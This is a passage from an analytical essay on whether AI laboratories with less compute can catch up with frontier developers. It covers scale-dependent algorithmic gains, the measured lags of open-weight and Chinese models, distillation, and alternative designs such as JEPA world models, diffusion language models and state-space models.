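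The researchers started with ablation experiments, removing an improvement from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss, or prediction error. Most individual changes to a small transformer saved less than twofold. All the changes together, including the move to transformers, saved 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7-fold. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into fragments brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

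Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of many sizes, up to 29 million weights. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the earlier design, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. For the rest, their fitted curves were

transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

where C is training compute in FLOP. The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage keeps increasing. It was about 8-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extended to a typical large training budget in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the curves and an adjustment for how developers then sized their models give 352-fold. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, a change of method whose benefit grows with the amount of compute.

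The other scale-dependent gain came from rebalancing model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla to test this, found that both should grow about equally, by roughly threefold. Following the newer advice makes little difference in small runs but gives a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets.

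All the improvements in the analysis give a combined 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets, and these two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same improvements might give only a 20-fold gain. A small laboratory can therefore use every published method and still benefit much less than a large one.

These totals depend on extrapolating from tiny models to about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

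The benefit of other improvements also depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The benefit of filtering out poor training text shrinks as compute grows. Filtering helps small models, but one study found that with enough compute it is better not to filter at all.

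Data may also have contributed more than the architecture experiments suggest. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what researchers measure as better algorithms is better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining published model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and newer designs as much as using 3.7 times. They caution that better designs mainly made very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't show.

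This helps an entrant that still trains on text, since it can download much of the improved data. But an entrant that teaches a system to predict physical movement has to assemble and clean its own data.

### When a better method looks worse

A scale-dependent method is especially difficult for a small entrant to use if the method is worse than the old one at small scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the avoidable loss is 10 × C^−0.05 for the old method and 30 × C^−0.07 for the new one. The two are equal when C^0.02 = 3, so C = 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the new method has the higher loss in any smaller run.

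The table uses the same chip speed and rent as the earlier estimate for Grok 4. The last column shows how much compute the old method would need to match the new one, as a multiple of the new method's compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of one run | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Efficiency of new method (old = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | $220 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1/35 |
| 10²² | $22,000 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1/5.5 |
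| 7 × 10²³ | $1.6 million | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 10²⁵ | $22 million | 0.56 | 0.53 | 2.9 |
| 2.3 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 0.48 | 0.43 | 10 |

For a laboratory that can afford only $22,000 a run, the new method would always do worse than the existing one. It matches the existing method in a run costing $1.6 million, which a funded start-up can manage, but matching it doesn't help a company with less compute than its rival. The tenfold advantage that SPRIND asked for appears only in a run costing about $500 million, far more than SPRIND's whole competition.

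A careful laboratory would train the new method at several small sizes first. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 15% with the new method and 11% with the old one, so the laboratory could predict the crossing from a few cheap runs. Investors would then have to trust that both trends continue, and a small error in either could move the crossing a long way. If the new method's loss at 10²⁰ FLOP is as shown but its true exponent is 0.065 instead of 0.07, the crossing moves to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a run of that size costs $30 million.

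Small tests can also overstate how well a method works. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining at OpenAI, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A frontier developer can check whether an idea holds up at larger scale with a run that uses a small part of its budget. Forethought argues that a method whose advantage depends on scale becomes easier to recognise as compute grows, because even a badly built version will clearly beat the old method. The leader may therefore be the first to notice that an entrant's idea works, or may find the idea independently.

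On the fitted curves, the transformer overtakes the LSTM at around 10¹³ FLOP, which a modern chip performs in a fraction of a second, so the transformer looked better at every practical size. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning is closer to the invented example. A model has to get some answers right before training can reward them, so the method would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

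Gundlach and colleagues say other methods might hurt small models but help large ones. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, since researchers usually drop a method that fails its first tests.

### What it has cost to demonstrate a new method

Most published innovations took little compute to demonstrate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper. The table shows how many would have fitted under various compute caps, and what the full amount of compute under each cap would cost at the same chip rent as before.

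| Cap on compute (FLOP) | Innovations possible under the cap, out of 36 | Cost of the full amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 18 | $2,200 |
| 10²² | 24 | $22,000 |
| 10²³ | 29 | $220,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | $2.2 million |

The experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, worth about $90 at this rate. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention took about $350,000 worth of computation. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, but some of these still required many chips. One method of spreading training across machines used hardware equivalent to nearly 500 Nvidia H100 processors.

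Barnett asked whether governments could slow AI research by limiting compute, and concluded that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow it dramatically. The same numbers imply that a late entrant with too few chips could still have a good idea and publish a convincing first test.

However, the numbers leave out much of what an entrant would have to spend. Barnett counted only experiments that appeared in the papers, which excludes failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. If a laboratory tries fifty ideas at $220,000 each and one works, it has spent $11 million to find that idea. Most of the 36 also improve parts of a transformer, so their inventors could start from software and settings that already worked, unlike an entrant that replaces the transformer.

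The computation needed for an innovation has also grown, by about 2.5 times a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. If that continues, the typical one will need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

These findings are more consistent with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they seem. The transformer was extremely valuable and cheap to demonstrate, but most of its value came later, in training runs only a few companies could afford.

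### Whether small budgets catch up in the end

There is a serious argument that the leaders' advantage in compute will eventually matter less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader that keeps raising its spending with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model. Each year, hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. Both developers benefit, so the meek one's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also spends 3.6 times more each year, which makes its growth 14-fold. Their formula for the loss is

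loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

where 1.7 is the unavoidable part. If both developers start with $1,000, or about 10²⁰ FLOP, it gives the following results for the avoidable part.

| Year | Leader's spending (meek = 1) | Meek developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
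| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader has almost no avoidable loss left. By year 10, the leader uses 340,000 times as much computing power for an advantage of 0.09. With the much smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, the peak would come after about ten years.

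The lag in the last column still grows, so the meek developer reaches each successive level of loss longer after the leader does, but the levels get closer together. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson describe a world in which being years behind matters less, but the meek developer never catches up.

The three researchers' evidence from real models is mixed. The best models at a given running cost have moved closer to the best models overall, but running cost is a weak indicator of training budget. When they used the number of weights as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or grow.

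The assumption that both developers gain equally from better algorithms is also doubtful, because the study of algorithmic progress found that most such gains since 2012 are much smaller at low compute. A developer with a fixed budget would still gain from cheaper chips, but its effective compute would probably grow more slowly than 3.9-fold a year.

They also acknowledge that the argument applies to models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and artificial training data can teach a model things that aren't in that text, so there may be no fixed limit for everyone to approach.

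The three then worked with others to determine when the argument holds. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that developers with small budgets converge on the leaders whenever a measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on an exam. Without a limit, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises only from 3.8 to 4.1 when compute increases a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

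Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a leader's model makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and a follower's on 1%, and a single mistake ruins a task. On five-step tasks, the leader succeeds 99.5% of the time and the follower 95%. If both then make a tenth as many mistakes, their success rates rise to 99.95% and 99.5%, and the gap almost disappears. But the longest task each can complete half the time rises from 693 steps to about 6,900 for the leader and from 69 to 693 for the follower, so the gap in steps grows tenfold.

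The same distinction applies in chess. Any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a larger computer no longer helps against human players, though it still helps against the strongest chess program.

A late entrant with little compute therefore has better prospects where customers need a job done to a fixed standard than where they pay for the longest tasks or for beating a rival's model. Fogelson and colleagues warn that even on a measure with a limit, the leaders may first pull further ahead, and private methods could slow convergence. An entrant that has to prove itself within three years would have to do so while the gap in the table is still widening.

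## How close have followers come by taking the leaders' own route?

A late entrant that tries a new method gives up one that already works, so it has to do better than it could have by copying the leaders. Chinese companies and other developers of open-weight models show what copying can achieve. Most of them use the same method as OpenAI and Anthropic, but with far less compute. In most measurements from 2026, the best of them have been four to eight months behind the leaders.

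### The measured lags

Every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI found an average lag of three and a half months in October 2025. In May 2026, it used a different method and found a lag of four months for the year so far.

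In its own tests on nine benchmarks in five fields, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, did better, matching GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested only hacking skills, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which takes 32 steps. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attacks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

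| Date | Tester | Follower | What the test covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models since 2023 | General ability | 3.5 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General ability | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models in 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 under a stricter rule) |
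| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Other estimates fall in the same range. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a lag of four to eight months at the end of 2025, based on outside data. Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. For the same month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

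### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from the rule for when a follower counts as caught up. For the May 2026 figure, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples of its benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate must be higher than the leader's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

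The measured lag also depends on which release it is counted from. Moonshot, another Beijing company, released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with an index value of 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind counting from GPT-5, the model it had overtaken, but five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the first leading model above its level. The government institutes use the first method and Epoch AI uses the second.

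Epoch AI's newer method also has an opposite effect, because it averages the lag over every day, including days when followers release nothing. Suppose a follower is four months behind when it releases a model and takes another four months to release a better one. Its lag grows from four months to eight in that time and averages six, but a test on release day would show four.

The choice of benchmarks can make an even larger difference. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was only two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, scored 81%. The gap was much wider on CAISI's unpublished programming test, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

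How far a gap in scores puts followers behind in time also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. A 3% gap is four months of progress if the leaders' scores rise by 9% a year, and a year of progress if they rise by 3%.

Testers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so its July figure showed a shorter lag. CAISI's results showed the general gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, which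 makes comparisons over several years difficult. The evidence is consistent with a lag that has moved up and down since 2025 without a clear trend.

### Three ways to keep up with less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asked how companies that spend so much less could stay so close to the frontier, and examined three possibilities: inventing better methods faster, reproducing the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

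Of these, only inventing faster could take a follower past the leader. Researchers who are short of chips have a strong reason to use them efficiently, and DeepSeek's changes to attention and reinforcement learning came from such an effort. A company can also take a bigger risk with a small training run than with a huge one. But testing ideas takes compute too, and the benefits of some of the best ideas grow with scale.

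The richer companies can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites a study which found that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Epoch AI concludes that the poorer companies are, if anything, likely to invent more slowly.

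Reproducing a method takes fewer resources than discovering it, and a follower can often do it from limited public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. However, even a company that understood a new method on the day the leader released it would need perhaps three months to train a model, and the leader would keep working during that time. Leaders can also learn from followers. When DeepSeek publishes a paper and releases a model's weights, OpenAI can study both.

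Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, helps followers the most. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers, often with their reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. About 4 billion word fragments were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion word fragments from Anthropic's Claude.

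The savings from distillation are hard to measure. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into existing open models, those models reached scores on competition mathematics that would otherwise have taken roughly hundreds of times more pretraining compute, but on graduate-level science the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only part of its training method. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a smaller and probably distilled version, only 56% of the time.

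Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. The version of R1 with 32 billion weights scored 62% on the science test, and the version with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, because a model that has to work through long tasks needs to learn from its own mistakes. Epoch AI, which describes its evidence as limited, guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, and that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier.

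### How much a tenfold shortage has cost in practice

Several Chinese models have come close to American ones that took about ten times as much compute to train. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has an index value of 148.2 in the data Epoch AI published in May. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 less than six months earlier with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11 times as much. OpenAI's o1 exceeded DeepSeek-R1 in training compute by about the same factor.

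These comparisons make the followers look somewhat better than they are. The figures for OpenAI's models are guesses by outsiders, and none of the totals includes failed experiments or the compute that went into any model a follower distilled.

Followers with a tenth of the leader's compute have stayed some months behind, and the earlier formula for the lag shows how much they must be gaining from better or borrowed methods. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, an equally efficient follower with a tenth of the compute should be 12 months behind. A lag of eight months implies that the follower uses its compute about twice as efficiently as the leader, and a lag of four months implies nearly five times. The growth rate is only an illustration, but the result is close to the several-fold gain that Epoch AI expected from distillation.

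Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, is the best evidence that a follower can do much better than that suggests. Moonshot said it beat several leading American models, though not the very best, on programming and agent tasks, according to a Swedish business report, Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*. Cloutier and colleagues argue that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the tasks that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

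The gap was larger on harder tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. On 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw in web browser software into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the leading American models did so in about half.

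Both results can be true, because a model can be good enough for much paid work and still fail at the longest and hardest tasks. Low prices make such a model more attractive to customers. One run of the network attack test cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. At their developers' list prices, a run would cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Kimi K3's results do not refute Epoch AI's conclusion about the frontier. That would require a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute to match their best models on hard, unpublished tests soon after release.

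### When borrowing gets harder

Followers depend on chips and model outputs that the leaders or their governments may withhold. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad and sometimes used smuggled chips. Electricity is a smaller problem for them. Qian notes that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory.

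By late November 2026, export controls and a crackdown on distillation were putting pressure on both kinds of borrowing, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The article reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind.

American politicians want to tighten the defences further. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report recommends penalising companies that extract them. This finding supports a policy the report's sponsors already favoured, but it is at least consistent with the technical evidence that distillation gives a developer the same benefit as several times the compute.

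The same report found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Qian also writes that Chinese laboratories buy specialised training data because China's own industry for producing it is still young. Defences against distillation would not affect this trade.

A nine-month lag is plausible under the earlier formula. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about six months behind if borrowing made it three times as efficient. The lag would grow to ten months if new controls halved the follower's share of compute, or to twelve months if it kept its chips but lost the whole benefit of borrowing.

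This is a forecast, and the followers may adapt. They already have models trained on earlier outputs, they can distil from each other's open models, and China may eventually make enough good chips of its own. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, said before these measures that the gap with the United States might be widening. Measurements from 2027 will show more clearly how much of the followers' progress depended on borrowing.

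### xAI and Meta had money and still fell behind

Two American latecomers faced no export controls and could afford more chips than almost anyone. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when OpenAI had already released GPT-4. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, level with OpenAI's o3 at 147.3. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later and moved ahead again.

Grok 4 used an estimated 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5, which scored higher. The compute figures for both models are speculative, but Epoch AI also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. xAI seems to have reached the frontier by using more compute, but less efficiently than OpenAI. By May 2026 the best listed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 12 points higher than Grok 4. A newcomer that catches up once has to keep spending at the leaders' rate to avoid falling behind again.

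Meta had done AI research for a decade before it released its first Llama language model in February 2023. Meta reached the frontier faster than xAI did. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, about equal to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta stayed level with the frontier for seven weeks, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133.5 on the index, which OpenAI's o1-preview had passed nearly seven months earlier.

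Meta then hired researchers from its rivals at great expense and moved away from releasing its best models' weights. Its Muse Spark, from April 2026, scored 155.1, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. In a year, Meta had cut its lag from about seven months to two by following the same route with more money and people. It has since released newer models, so the two-month lag was its position in the spring.

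The Llama models also account for part of the difference between Epoch AI's average lags for open-weight and Chinese models. When Llama 3.1 was level with the frontier, the open-weight lag was close to zero, but Chinese models were still well behind.

### What an entrant on a different route can borrow

Any entrant can rent the same chips as the leaders, hire people who know how to train large networks and use the leaders' models to write its software. How much more it can reuse from the leaders depends on which part of their method it replaces.

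A laboratory whose model replaces the transformer but still produces text can use distillation, because training on a stronger model's answers doesn't require the two models to share an internal design. The laboratory could also buy the practice tasks and automatic checks that developers use for reinforcement learning, which have become more important as post-training has grown. According to an estimate that Qian cites, post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pretraining would fall from 67% to 7%. A new design that reduced the compute needed for pretraining would therefore save the leaders little unless it also reduced the compute needed for reinforcement learning or produced a better model to start from.

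A laboratory that gives up text prediction, as AMI Labs wants to, can borrow much less from the leaders. A language model can label videos or describe how a pushed cup will slide off a table, but it can't supply millions of precise records of how cups move when a robot pushes them. Nobody sells a model whose outputs would provide most of the training data the new system needs. The laboratory also can't learn from a leader which experiments to skip. But a company that never relied on distillation loses nothing when the leaders block it.

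If copying the leader's capabilities makes a follower three times as efficient, an entrant that can't copy needs a method three times as efficient as the leader's to match that follower with the same compute. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower would be about six months behind the leader, and an entrant with a method ten times as efficient would be level with the leader. With a hundredth of the compute, the follower would be 18 months behind and the entrant 12.

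A new method is therefore a more reasonable gamble for a small laboratory that would be 18 months behind anyway than for a company with Meta's budget. The larger company can expect to get within a few months of the frontier by copying, and would risk that position if it relied entirely on an unproven method.

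## Which different routes are being tried now, and can the leaders adopt them?

Investors have put about $40 billion into more than 40 new AI laboratories in three years, according to Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that has backed several of them. Most of these laboratories are betting on a particular technique. Four such techniques each change a different part of the leaders' approach. JEPA world models change what the network predicts, diffusion changes the order in which it generates text, state-space models change how it stores information from earlier input, and agents that learn from experience change where the training data come from.

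### World models that predict in an abstract space

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design that learns from video by predicting a summary of the next frame. He called it a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text exactly, but doing the same with video would mean predicting every pixel, and most of that detail is unpredictable and useless. For example, a driver doesn't need to know how each leaf on a roadside tree will move.

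A JEPA for video has an encoder, which turns each frame into a list of numbers called features, and a predictor, which uses the current features to predict those of the next frame. In robotics, the predictor also takes the robot's next movement as input. Training compares the prediction with the features that the encoder computes from the real next frame. The encoder can leave out details that can't be predicted. But if it gave every frame the same features, the predictions would be accurate but useless. Researchers prevent this by forcing the features to spread out, or by training the encoder first and then freezing it.

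In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe the largest predictor of this kind so far. They built it at Meta with 8 billion weights and trained it on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 types of robot. They set a task by giving the system a photograph of the desired result. A search program then tries many sequences of movements in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted features are closest to the photograph's. For example, the photograph's features might be (3, 1). If the predictor gives (2, 1) for moving left and (0, 2) for moving right, the differences add up to 1 and 4, so the robot moves left.

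Planning is much faster when a model doesn't generate images. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that an earlier JEPA planned each movement in about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a system that generated images. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), that JEPA learned mostly from internet video and needed only 62 hours of robot recordings.

On a real robot arm, the largest RoboJEPA model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them elsewhere in 27%. Zholus and colleagues also tested two robot models that were developed from language models and took written instructions. One succeeded in 5% of attempts at grasping, none at lifting, and 53% at picking and placing. The other succeeded in 22%, 12% and 40%, respectively. The researchers warn that the comparison is loose because the systems differed in their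 training and in how they received their goals.

Their evidence on scaling is more useful to an investor. Prediction error fell steadily as training compute rose from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is about a five-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the errors of the two largest well. But the curve is already flattening. On the real-robot test, the fitted error falls from about 0.07 above its floor at 10²⁰ FLOP to less than 0.01 above it in the largest run, so more compute would add little without better data or training. Some abilities also appeared late. No model could push an object towards a target until training reached about 10²² FLOP, so a $2,200 experiment would have missed that ability.

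LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express's *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI Labs had no product or research result of its own at the time. But in December 2025, LeCun and some of his future staff had published VL-JEPA, a model that answers questions about images. It reportedly matched the best slightly larger models with 2.85 times fewer text-generating operations. Chief executive Alexandre LeBrun has said that commercial uses could take years, according to heise online's *World model instead of LLM*.

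LeCun calls large language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). His company wants systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions, which Fortune (2025) contrasted with predicting the next word. His criticism of language models' planning has become less convincing, because the best ones now complete UK AISI's 32-step network attack in most attempts, although that shows planning on a computer rather than in the physical world.

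The complaint about physics and memory has more support. In a November essay summarised in *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind lists building models of the world and learning continuously among the things that current systems still do poorly. He adds that researchers disagree about whether better versions of existing designs will fix this.

The basic JEPA has a weakness with text because it makes only one prediction. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) explains that this works only when the average of the possible outcomes is also a sensible outcome. After "I'd like a cup of", the next word may be "tea" or "coffee", and the average of their features may not correspond to any drink. A language model avoids this problem by giving each word its own probability.

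The two methods are also more similar than their advocates suggest. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) argues that predicting the next fragment has the mathematical form of a JEPA that matches a passage with its continuation. Researchers have also added a JEPA objective to ordinary language models, which takes about twice the compute of normal fine-tuning.

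Data may be a harder problem than architecture. In May 2026 LeCun and two colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, one version of JEPA recovers the true state of the world, such as an object's position and speed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes their test on a simulated arm with two joints. When the training data covered all positions evenly, the features the model learned accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. They never accounted for more than half when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, as most real robot recordings do.

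### Language models that write by diffusion

Nearly every frontier model writes one word or part of a word at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at once. To train one, developers hide a random share of the words in a passage and have the model predict them from the words on both sides. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) gives LLaDA, an open model from 2025, as an example. To write, the model guesses every blank, keeps the most probable guesses and repeats the process for the remaining blanks.

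An answer of 200 words takes about 200 passes through an ordinary model, but only 20 if a diffusion model fills ten blanks in each pass. This saves time because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory on every pass, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. But the diffusion model chooses the words within each pass independently of each other. If a sentence could end in "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles", filling both blanks at once may produce "San Angeles". Using more passes prevents such errors but gives up some of the speed.

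Backers of diffusion mainly object that conventional language models are slow, and they are right. Inception Labs, founded by the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon, raised $50 million in November 2025. One of its coding models writes more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second on a single Nvidia chip. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, from May 2025, averaged 1,479 tokens a second. It scored 89.6% on a simple programming test, against 90.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model, but 40.4% against 56.5% on graduate-level science.

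Shen Nie and colleagues compared the two methods at equal compute in 2024. Diffusion models improved with scale at about the same rate as ordinary ones, but needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. That figure may be too high, because researchers can calculate only an upper limit on a diffusion model's true loss. A few months later, the same group trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights that was roughly competitive with Meta's Llama 3 model of that size.

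Diffusion may do better when text is scarce. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found in 2025 that diffusion overtakes the usual method when developers train repeatedly on the same limited text. The repeated training takes a lot of extra compute, so diffusion would help a rich laboratory that has run out of text more than a poor newcomer.

### State-space and hybrid models

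A transformer stores numbers for every earlier word, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size. In the simplest version the summary is a single number:

new state = a × old state + b × input.

With a = 0.9, a word ten steps back still counts for 35% of its original weight, and a word a hundred steps back counts for almost nothing. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, from December 2023, computes new values of a and b for each word, so it can keep a name and discard filler. LSTMs also kept a running summary, but had to process a text in order. In Mamba, a and b don't depend on the previous summary, so a chip can process a whole training text in parallel.

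A state-space model compresses what it has read into a fixed-size summary, which can't hold every detail. If it is asked for one number from a long telephone list, it may not have stored that number, whereas a transformer can look back at the list. Developers therefore build hybrids, which have many state-space layers and a few attention layers for exact recall.

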